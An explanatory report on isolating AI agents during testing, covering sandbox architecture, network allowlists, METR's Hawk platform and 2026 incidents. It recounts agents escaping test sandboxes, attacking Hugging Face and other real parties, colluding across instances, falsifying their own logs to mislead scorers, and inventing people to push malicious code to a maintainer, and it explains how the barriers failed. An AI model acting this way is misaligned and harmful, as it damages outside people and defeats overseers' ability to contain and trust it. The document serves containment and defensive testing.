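Strong isolation in one area may do nothing for another. If the warranty agent's payment tool is connected to a real bank, the agent can defraud a customer even if its host is very secure. But restricting the tools can make the host and network easier to isolate. An agent that can only look up records and send mock emails can't run programs of its own choosing, so it has far fewer ways to exploit a flaw in the host.

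Testers can't always take advantage of this, because a propensity test needs the tools the agent will have in deployment. If those include a command line, the host and network barriers have to be strong enough to contain an agent that uses one.

### One command, there and back

Suppose the warranty agent needs to see which documents the company holds on a customer. In Inspect, the command takes this route:

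1. The harness sends the conversation so far to the model, with a description of the available tools.
2. The model's reply includes a request to list the files in the customer's folder.
3. The harness finds the matching tool and runs it in its own process.
4. The tool's code passes the listing command through a special interface to the sandbox.
5. The command runs in the sandbox and produces a list of file names. Inspect limits such output to 10 megabytes by default.
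6. The harness receives the list, records it and adds it to the conversation, and then calls the model again.

Only the fifth step takes place inside the sandbox. AISI's *Sandboxing* stresses that starting a sandbox does not move the tool's own code into it. An email tool written in the usual way would therefore send its messages from the harness, and the sandbox's network rules would not stop them.

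The harness stays outside the sandbox partly because it holds credentials (passwords and digital keys that give access to other services), which can't leak from the sandbox if they never enter it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, applies this rule in Hawk, the testing platform it built on top of Inspect. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the agent's environment contains neither a key to the model nor the address of the service used to reach the model. Even the harness holds only a short-lived pass to an intermediary, and Hawk rejects any configuration that includes a provider's key.

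An exercise at Anthropic shows why isolation is safer than relying on the model's judgement. A researcher posing as a helpful contact persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, the company's programming agent, an ordinary-looking prompt that included an instruction to send out stored credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences that look for instructions from strangers had nothing to detect, because the request came from the user. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, only limits on the agent's file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented this.

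Keeping the harness outside also puts the logs, the answer key and the scoring program beyond the agent's reach.

This arrangement leaves a powerful program outside the barrier. Anthropic at first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a sealed virtual machine, so that no outside component could grant an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the agent could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic then moved the agent's control program outside, kept code execution inside, and judged the loss of security to be minimal. In a test, the harness also reads everything the sandbox sends back, and AISI is preparing for the possibility that an agent could use that output to attack the harness.

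### Whose kernel serves the program

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program needs it to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it, so the strength of host isolation depends largely on which kernel handles the agent's requests.

An ordinary container gives a program its own files and a limited view of the machine, but the program still uses the host's kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel, and this substitute runs as an ordinary program on the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel, kept apart from the host by a separate layer of software or hardware called the hypervisor. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the main difference between the company's microVM sandboxes and containers is the private kernel. Testers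 can also disconnect a computer from every network, which is called an air gap.

| Barrier | Kernel that serves the agent's program | What a flaw could expose | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's | The host and every other sandbox on it | Few: almost all software runs unchanged |
| gVisor | A substitute that runs on the host | The gVisor process first, then the host if further restrictions also fail | Extra work for each kernel request, and some missing functions |
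| MicroVM | Its own | Only the microVM if its kernel fails, but the host if the hypervisor fails | Start-up time, fixed memory, and some software that will not run |
| Air-gapped machine | The machine's own, unless it also runs one of the above | Everything on that machine, including the test records | No remote services, and slow preparation |

The air gap belongs on the network axis as much as on this one. Babcock and colleagues noted that disconnecting a computer does nothing to protect the test data or the hardware from the system being tested. They also warned that developers tend to create unplanned connections when the gap gets in their way. Inspect can run on a disconnected machine if the testers load all the software beforehand. The model must also be on the machine, which rules out most commercial models unless the model's developer takes part. The warranty company buys its model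 as an online service, so an air gap around the whole test isn't realistic.

Compatibility problems can determine which isolation method a tester chooses. Some installations of Hawk use microVMs for tests at the stricter of its two security levels. In these microVMs, Chromium's built-in security features fail, and so do older 32-bit programs unless the operator enables them. METR's *Isolation Levels* advises running tasks that depend on the browser's protections under gVisor instead. A tester who ignores such details might record that an agent can't use a browser when the browser never started.

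Stronger isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not see inside its virtual machine, because the barrier that contained the agent also blocked monitoring. To compensate, Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as watching live. A tester who needs live monitoring has to build it into the sandbox from the start.

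A sandbox's weakest point may be outside the barriers in this table. Anthropic reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network filter it wrote itself. Years of attacks have exposed many of the flaws in widely used barriers, but a company's new mock payment service has not been tested in this way.

Testers sometimes weaken host isolation for convenience. They often want to share a folder between the sandbox and their own computer, but an agent that can write to that folder might change the settings of later tests. Inspect blocks such writable folders unless the testers explicitly allow them, and suggests copying files in or sharing the folder as read-only. NVIDIA recommends blocking all changes to configuration files, wherever they are, because programs outside the sandbox may act on them.

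### Closing the network, then opening parts of it

The fail-safe default for a network is to block all outbound traffic and add exceptions. Hawk does this for every sandbox. Without further settings, the agent's commands can reach only the other machines in the same test and the directory that lists them.

Testers can easily lose this default by accident. If they supply no configuration file for a Docker container, Inspect generates one with the network switched off. If they write their own, it replaces the generated file, and Docker then allows outbound internet access unless they switch it off. Someone who adds a configuration file only to give the agent more memory could connect the agent to the internet without noticing.

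Many tests need a few exceptions, usually so that the agent can download software. The testers then write a list of permitted hosts, and a proxy (a program that relays traffic) checks each request against it. In Hawk the proxy runs outside the sandbox, so even an agent with full control inside it can't rewrite the list. Hawk's standard proxy matches names exactly, so permission for one site doesn't extend to its subdomains. It also rejects a permitted name that leads to a private address, such as that of a machine inside the company's network.

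Claude Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own service to work, so that service was on its list of permitted hosts. An outside report showed that an attacker could use the service to get a user's files, and the filter allowed this because the service was on the list. Anthropic now treats each entry on a list as a "capability grant", which permits everything that anyone can do at that address. It fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own pass.

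Under Lampson's transitivity rule, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless it is trusted. Testers can't confine the permitted services an agent calls, because those belong to someone else, so they have to trust each service or restrict what the agent can ask of it. For hosts on its basic list, Hawk's proxy accepts requests to read but not to upload, so an agent can copy a public code repository but can't publish changes to it. This limits the damage, but a read request can still carry some information out. METR warns that none of the networks it offers for its most closely recorded microVMs fully prevents data from reaching a permitted host.

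For each host on the list, the testers should therefore ask what a stranger could do there. A site that accepts uploads, sends messages or runs code adds much more to the boundary than one that only serves files, even if the agent needs it only for downloads.

Hawk also has a single setting that allows access to the whole internet. On most of its runtimes, this also removes the proxy that records requests and limits uploads. A team that chooses this setting to avoid the tedium of naming each host may lose these protections without realising it.

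### Tools that run on the provider's servers

Model providers offer web search, code execution and connections to other services as part of the model, and they run these tools on their own servers rather than in the sandbox. The servers return the results with the rest of the model's reply. The sandbox's network rules have no effect on this traffic, because it starts in another company's data centre.

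METR advises testers to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk tests unless they are the subject of the test. Hawk's operators can enforce this by setting the intermediary between the harness and the provider to reject requests for web search and for provider-run code with network access. With this setting on, the intermediary also rejects any request that refers to an image or file by its web address, since the provider's server would have to fetch it. The error message does not mention the security setting, because the model under test may read it.

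This protection is optional, and a strict sandbox does not guarantee it. The restriction applies to a whole batch of tests, because they share one pass to the intermediary. If most of the batch runs at the lower security level, the few strict tests in it can still use the provider's tools. Hawk warns about this when the batch starts.

Tool servers, separate programs that connect an agent to things like calendars or databases, raise the same problem. Docker runs local ones on the user's own computer, outside the microVM, and says to treat them as trusted parts of the host. An inventory for the warranty test should list where each tool runs as well as what it does.

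### How METR's Hawk combines the barriers

Hawk offers two levels of isolation, and a run uses the standard level unless the operator or the tester chooses strict.

| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel for the agent's commands | Usually the host's | gVisor's or a microVM's own |
| Extra privileges | A program can gain them | A program keeps only those it started with |
| Decision to open the network | The test's author | The person configuring the batch |
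| Internet access by default | None | None |
| Graphics processors | Available | Only by explicit exception |

The third row matters when testers download tests that other people wrote. At the standard level, a test's settings file can turn on internet access, and a tester may never read that file. At the strict level, the test can request access but can't grant it.

Strict isolation also follows the fail-safe principle. If Hawk can't provide one of the strict controls, it stops the run instead of using a weaker sandbox without warning. It refuses tests that switch off the network rules, add cases while running, or ask for internet access when the batch allows none. It also refuses sessions in which a person does the task for comparison, because strict isolation leaves that person no way to log in.

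If a test asks for five hosts and the batch permits only three, Hawk drops the other two without an error message. The agent sees only failed connections, and a tester could mistake the result for a lack of capability. METR recommends a small trial run first.

Strict isolation still lets the agent have administrator rights and a writable file system, because most tests would fail without them. But an administrator inside a strict sandbox keeps only a few of the usual powers.

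Graphics processors, which many AI research tasks need, are the main exception. Babcock and colleagues identified them as a weak point in 2016 because they share memory with the host and lack the protections built into ordinary processors. Ten years later, none of Hawk's hardened runtimes can give a sandbox access to one. A tester who needs one has to allow it explicitly, and that part of the sandbox then runs as an ordinary container on the host's kernel, though the other strict controls remain. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR suggests either blocking internet access, monitoring more closely and requiring human approval, or moving the test to dedicated machines.

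METR measured how much one of its most tightly secured configurations slows programs down. The configuration uses Kata, a type of microVM, on a network setting that gives the virtual machine no network card. On half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another made about 35 starts a second, compared with about 410 in the same kind of microVM on an open network. At those rates, a job that starts 10,000 programs in sequence would take nearly five minutes instead of 24 seconds. Monitoring causes the slowdown, because each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. Running jobs in parallel reduces the difference. Eight loops at once made about 190 starts a second, compared with about 360 on the open network, and with 64 loops there was no difference.

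Whether this matters depends on the test. A programming agent that builds large pieces of software might run out of time and appear less capable than it is. The warranty agent looks up a record and writes an email, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second makes no difference.

Isolation limits where an agent can go but doesn't control what it does there, so METR recommends that a person approve the agent's actions as they happen during high-risk runs. But Anthropic found that Claude Code's users accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. When it added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely, requests fell by 84%. Testers can likewise let the agent take routine actions freely within the barriers and require human approval only for the few actions that need it.

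### A sandbox for the warranty agent

In the warranty company's sandbox, the agent gets the four tools it will have in deployment, which read the inbox, look up a guarantee, send an email and charge a card. It has no command line or web search, because the deployed agent won't have them either.

The code for these tools runs in the harness, so the company has to change what the code does as well as where the agent runs. The email tool passes messages to a mock mail server inside the sandbox, and the payment tool passes payments to a mock payment service there. The company also removes the real mail password and payment key from the harness and any computer it can reach. If a programmer has left some of the original code in place by mistake, that code then has no credentials to send an email or take a payment.

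For the host, the company chooses Hawk's strict level and accepts whichever hardened runtime its installation provides. It doesn't need the exception for graphics processors, since the model runs on the provider's hardware. The agent's workspace, the mail server and the payment service share a private network with no route outside. The scoring rules and the correct guarantee dates go in a separate container that has no network but that the harness can still read.

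The list of permitted hosts is empty, and the provider's own tools are switched off. AISI found that an agent can learn who is testing it from the network settings, so machine names should be neutral too.

The connection to the model's provider has to stay open, and the harness sends everything the agent reads through it. If the company copied its test records from real customers, their names and purchases would leave the company on every run, even with the connection working as intended. The company should invent the customers instead. Their email addresses can use a domain reserved for testing, which nobody can register, so an email that got out would not reach a real person. Their card numbers can be ones that no bank has issued.

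Before the first run, an engineer tries to contact the company's real mail server and bank from inside the sandbox and confirms that both attempts fail. This doesn't test code that runs in the harness, so the engineer also sends an email and charges a card through the agent's own tools, then looks for both in the mock services' logs. The company should repeat these checks whenever someone changes the configuration.

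Some risk remains. gVisor or the hypervisor may have an undiscovered flaw, although this agent has no command line with which to exploit it. The harness still has internet access, and a fault in its code could do more harm than a fault inside the sandbox. People can also undo the barriers. For example, a tester might allow access to a real host while debugging a failed run, then forget to remove the permission. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the agents reached real people through a connection that the testers had opened on purpose.

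For the warranty agent, the most likely cause of harm is probably a working password or old email code left in the harness. Spending an afternoon searching for these would protect customers better than moving from gVisor to a microVM. For an agent that writes and runs attack software, a kernel flaw is a much more serious concern, and a microVM's stronger barrier is justified.

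## How isolation failed in 2026 and what testers changed

During cyber tests in 2026, agents that could write and run attack software reached real companies and real people. In the three best-documented failures, OpenAI thought its agents could use an approved internal service but get no further, Anthropic thought its agents had no internet connection, and AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose.

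| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers assumed | Agents could fetch software through an approved service and go no further | The sandboxes, built by an outside partner, had no internet access | Agents would use the internet only to download tools |
| What was true | Flaws in the service opened a way out | The connection was open | Agents also used the internet against real people |
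| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, the main victim, within days, and then OpenAI | Anthropic, up to seven months later | AISI, within three days |
| Who suffered | Hugging Face and customers of two other companies | Four organisations | Agents targeted software developers, but AISI found no resulting harm |

### OpenAI: a permitted service failed as a barrier

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service connected to the internet. The agents reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in this service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected it to hold material about the test.

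The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the package service to exchange messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the service, and OpenAI discovers that someone has taken administrator control of it |
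| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

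The June alert was the clearest missed chance. Responders traced it to the test and recognised that agents were exchanging messages through the package service, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders handling the crash did not know about the messages or see why they mattered. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted the tests, and the agents found another way out a day later.

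According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it when it publicly disclosed the intrusion, which it also reported to the police. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also misused a customer's account at one other company and a customer's application at another.

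OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. These agents realised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. A few agents refused to take part.

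OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to look up solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were more interested in how the scoring program worked. Many agents had already obtained the hidden text that counted as an answer, but they believed that the scorer would reject it unless they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an answer was found. It would therefore have credited an agent for an answer it got by cheating, and the break-in could not have improved these agents' scores.

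The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions, again to mislead the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, but Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. A tester investigating a breach therefore can't assume that the agent's transcript is complete, and needs logs that the agent can't access.

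The outside investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. Their findings about the agents' conduct are well supported because they worked from more than a thousand unedited transcripts, but OpenAI supplied the account of the earlier alerts and of why nobody stopped the tests.

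### Anthropic and Irregular: a sealed sandbox was open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks. Anthropic's prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

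In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into the systems of a security company that had installed the package. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. None of the organisations Anthropic was able to contact had noticed anything.

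The first review missed a case because Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts quickly, and the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then identified a fourth incident, from January, involving the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had tried eight times to abandon its exercise. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the agent took administrator control of a third party's machine and viewed one person's private information.

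In a wider search, Anthropic checked 481 million transcripts, more than three thousand times as many as in its first review, and found no further incidents of similar severity. The wider search is reassuring because it found all four known cases. But it depended on automated screening for signs of internet access, and the first review shows that a search can fail when testers are wrong about which runs had a connection.

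Irregular's own account has drawn less confidence. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the problem to "a single evaluation scenario" and says that later disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. Anthropic had said in July that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular's focus on the incident with the matching company name may explain part of the difference. But its broader statement is hard to reconcile with the fact that a malicious package reached strangers' computers by another route.

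Irregular also argues that the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the target was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. This is a good argument about capability, but it doesn't cover how likely each model would be to try.

The two companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the agents received internal addresses for the target and were never told to attack a real website. Anthropic says its prompts placed no limits on where an agent could look. Both statements can be true, because an agent can be told where its target is without being told that everything else is off limits.

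### AISI: the testers granted internet access

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, and that the margin between failure and success was narrow.

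The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the team found the problem through general network monitoring, and nobody had been watching what the agents did. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

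In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in runs where agents had all the instructions they needed.

Other developers that have disclosed undesired behaviour by agents include Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to the Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

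Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong, and they do not always volunteer it. Reuters reported in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after Reuters had made it public. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. It has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has given METR wide access to information about its four incidents for an initial eight weeks, including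 access to staff who may share confidential information.

### Were the barriers or the models at fault?

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to a "harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). Its agents had been looking for a hidden text, as instructed, and the prompt had wrongly described where they were. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its most recent, had stopped without prompting.

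By September, Anthropic had changed its view. After experiments on what the models believed, it concluded that they had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It said it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. It also found that the research model may have stopped by luck, because in most reruns it kept attacking.

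In contrast, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the incidents in the same disclosure as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four independent model failures. Its reason was that all four happened in one partner's environments. The shared supplier explains why so many of Anthropic's agents had an open connection, but not why an agent that found one used it to attack strangers.

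Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same kind of test, did so in one of 35. If both models had the same underlying rate, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in fifty. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, which they were not, because some agents used accounts and material that earlier agents had left online.

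Anthropic later restarted the Mythos 5 run from a point shortly before its attack on the open-source project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. This is the best evidence that the model's conduct mattered, since all four models faced the same situation. The replays don't show how often the other models would reach that situation by themselves.

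*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in other models from several developers. It recommends that testers count harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

OpenAI's investigation suggests that training contributed to the conduct. In one training run for its research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts and sometimes earned a reward for it. Faults in the training tasks made this worse, because an agent that could not solve a task as intended had more reason to look for another way.

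The evidence supports both explanations. A sealed network would have prevented Anthropic's incidents regardless of what the models were like, as Anthropic says, and a better-behaved model would have done much less with an open network. Testers can't count on good behaviour, so AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But the model's conduct matters more after release, when an agent may need the internet to do its job and is no longer isolated from the public.

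Better barriers may also not be enough for the tests themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In early July, OpenAI's repair held for about a day, which supports this concern.

### The new rules

OpenAI responded to its failure by putting several independent barriers around high-risk tests. The agents' code must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and another in the surrounding system. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, so that none of them offers a less protected way out. In effect, this applies Lampson's transitivity rule to services like the one that failed. The extra layers help only if they fail separately, so two network filters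 that depend on the same administrator password protect little better than one.

**Checks before each run** address the Irregular failure. Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the open connection. The connection check proposed for the warranty agent is a simple version of this validation. Anthropic also now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without safeguards.

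Irregular adds that testers should repeat the check on fictional names. When it designed the scenario, it searched for real companies with the same name but missed a little-known website. Even a thorough search goes out of date, because anyone can register a new address later. Reserved addresses, like those in the warranty test, remove this risk more reliably than searching.

AISI now checks that **tasks can be solved** by the intended route, which addresses the faulty prompts in its own test. The OpenAI incident is a stronger reason for this check. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that were stuck had more reason to look for help, and they had large reasoning budgets to keep looking.

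Checking tasks before a run cannot remove every impossible one. In the January incident, Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its own target during the run, so even a perfect check would have passed the task. OpenAI is also training its models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely, and rewarding them for how they handle a task as well as for finishing it.

Testers are also **stating the scope in the model's instructions**. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it thought models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that instructions and a harness like those its customers use could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

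But instructions cannot replace a barrier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew they were outside their task. In AISI's later experiments, Mythos 5 attacked about as often after testers added a statement that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. A written scope helps most when a model is honestly confused, as when Opus 4.7 believed a real company was part of its exercise. It also makes any remaining violation easier to interpret.

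**Live monitoring** would have helped in all three cases. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that incident closely, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of escape. Anthropic has introduced monitors that block actions live, and AISI is building some that can flag or block them.

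Cyber tests are unusually hard to monitor because an agent doing what the testers asked looks like an attacker. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the legitimate activity too. In its tests, real incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A monitor therefore needs a record of which targets belong to the test, which is another reason to write the scope down.

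On 27 June, the run continued after an alert because nobody had decided to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rules for **stopping a test**, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents. OpenAI's agents sent almost 300 messages and files in an average half-hour of the attack, and OpenAI's target for issuing the alert is another 30 minutes. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without human involvement. False alarms would then interrupt legitimate tests, but testers can restart those, so an interruption is less serious than a theft of data that can't be undone.

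### Cost and missed capabilities

OpenAI says the new protections required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It paused part of the training of its latest models to strengthen security, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published its account in August. Smaller testers have less time to spare. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations in the 48 to 72 hours before a model's release, so an extra day of checks would take up a large share of that time.

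Writing down the scope and testing whether a connection is closed take little work, and either might have prevented some of the Anthropic incidents. The warranty company could adopt both rules in an afternoon. Rebuilding a research network is expensive, and only organisations testing agents with advanced hacking skills are likely to need to do it.

A stricter test may also miss what a model can do. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate the danger of releasing a model. If testers then approve the model with weak safeguards, they shift the risk from the test to the public. AISI made a similar judgement about earlier models, and accepts that it did not reconsider soon enough as their capabilities grew.

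How much of a model's capability a restriction hides depends on where the restriction acts. A network barrier does not suppress the model's attempts, and testers can recover some of the lost realism by copying the necessary tools and documents into the sandbox. A filter or a cautious prompt acts on the model's behaviour, so it may suppress legitimate attempts along with harmful ones. Before adopting OpenAI's customer-style setup for capability tests, testers would need to check that it does not reduce the number of properly solved tasks along with the number of attacks.

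Safe stopping raises the same difficulty. A task that no model has solved may be impossible, or it may be the one that first reveals a dangerous new skill. If testers remove all such tasks, or train agents to give up on them early, their results will look better than they should. Where possible, testers can have a human expert or a reference program confirm that each task has a solution, and keep the hard ones that do. If nobody can confirm that a task has a solution, the agent should be free to keep trying, but only in a sandbox with no route to anyone outside.

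## Simulated tools, people and worlds

An agent isolated in a sandbox can't reach a mail server, a bank or a customer, so testers build substitutes. Without them, a test of an agent that handles warranty claims would end when its first email failed. The results depend heavily on how realistically the substitutes respond. If a simulated bank gives an impossible answer, the agent's next action is a reaction to that error and may reveal little about how it would treat a real customer.

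### Three kinds of substitute

The most faithful substitute is the real software, running on a closed network with invented data. OpenAgentSafety's office websites work this way. Deleting a file removes it, and access settings block the same people they would in a company. But testers have to install and reset every program, and they can't get a copy of some services, such as a bank's payment system.

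A scripted replica is a small program that imitates a tool by following fixed rules. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) used replicas of six tools for a fictional asset manager in Hong Kong, including a search over 415 invented contacts and an email tool that logged each message and reported success. An agent had to send performance updates to eligible clients while a simulated manager complained that it was reaching too few people. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they didn't.

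Testers can also describe a tool to a language model and have the model write what the tool would probably return. The tool itself doesn't need to run, so testers can imitate a traffic-control system without access to one.

| Substitute | Source of the replies | Typical error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in a closed network | The program itself | Data or settings that no real office would have | Installing and resetting every program |
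| Scripted replica | Fixed rules | A wrong answer to a request that the programmer did not foresee | Writing and checking rules for each tool |
| Model-simulated tool | A language model's prediction | A reply that contradicts an earlier one | Checking the replies for consistency |

Testers can choose a different substitute for each tool. The warranty company could run a real mail server, script the payment service and have a model play the customer.

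In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) classified 40 benchmarks by how realistic their test environments were. Only five used real tools in containers or live systems. Li and colleagues report that the more realistic benchmarks consistently found more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones covering similar risks. The benchmarks also differed in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not explain the whole difference. Still, a crude simulation may miss unsafe behaviour that a more realistic test would reveal.

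### One simulated exchange, step by step

Suppose a model simulates both the guarantee lookup and the payment tool in the warranty test. Before the run, the testers write down a hidden state, a list of facts available to the simulator but not to the agent. It records that the customer's guarantee has thirteen months left, that she has bought no warranty and that nobody has charged her card.

1. The agent requests the customer's guarantee record.
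2. The harness sends this request to the simulator, along with a description of the tool, the hidden state and all earlier requests.
3. The simulator writes a reply in the tool's usual format, stating that the guarantee has thirteen months left. The harness passes only this reply to the agent.
4. The agent tells the customer that her guarantee is about to run out. She agrees to buy a warranty, and the agent requests a charge to her card.
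5. The simulator confirms the charge. It also has to update the hidden state in three places: the card's balance, the customer's warranty record and the week's sales total.
6. A judge, often another model, compares the agent's email with the guarantee record that the agent received, and marks the email as a lie.

This arrangement makes containment easier because the card and the payment exist only as text. But the simulator is also a model, so the company has to switch off the provider's own tools for both the simulator and the agent.

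### How a wrong reply creates or hides a violation

Suppose the agent looks up the guarantee a second time and the simulator returns an expiry date from last week. If the agent then emails the customer that she has no cover, it is honestly reporting what it read, but a judge that compares the email with the original hidden state would wrongly record a lie.

An inconsistent reply from the simulator can also hide a real lie by the agent. For example, the agent might add a note with a false expiry date to the customer's file, and at the next lookup the simulator might copy that date instead of using the hidden state. A judge that checked only the latest record would find that it matched the agent's email.

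*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven models could simulate tools. It gave each model a tool's code, a request and the complete state before the request, then compared the model's prediction with the result of running the code. When a request changed nothing, every model predicted the state correctly at least 97% of the time. When a request changed between three and six items, GPT-5.4 wrote exactly the right reply in 75% of cases but predicted the right state in only 17.5%.

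These errors are hard to notice. For four of the models, when the state was wrong after three or more changes, the reply was still fully correct at least half the time. In the warranty test, the simulator could confirm the payment but fail to add the warranty to the customer's record. Nothing would look wrong until the agent checked the record, found no warranty and charged her again.

The figures may understate what simulators can do. The models ran without extended reasoning, and Liu and colleagues counted a state as wrong if any detail differed, including clock times that a model can't predict without running the code. But every prediction started from a correct state, whereas in a long test the simulator has to build on its own earlier mistakes.

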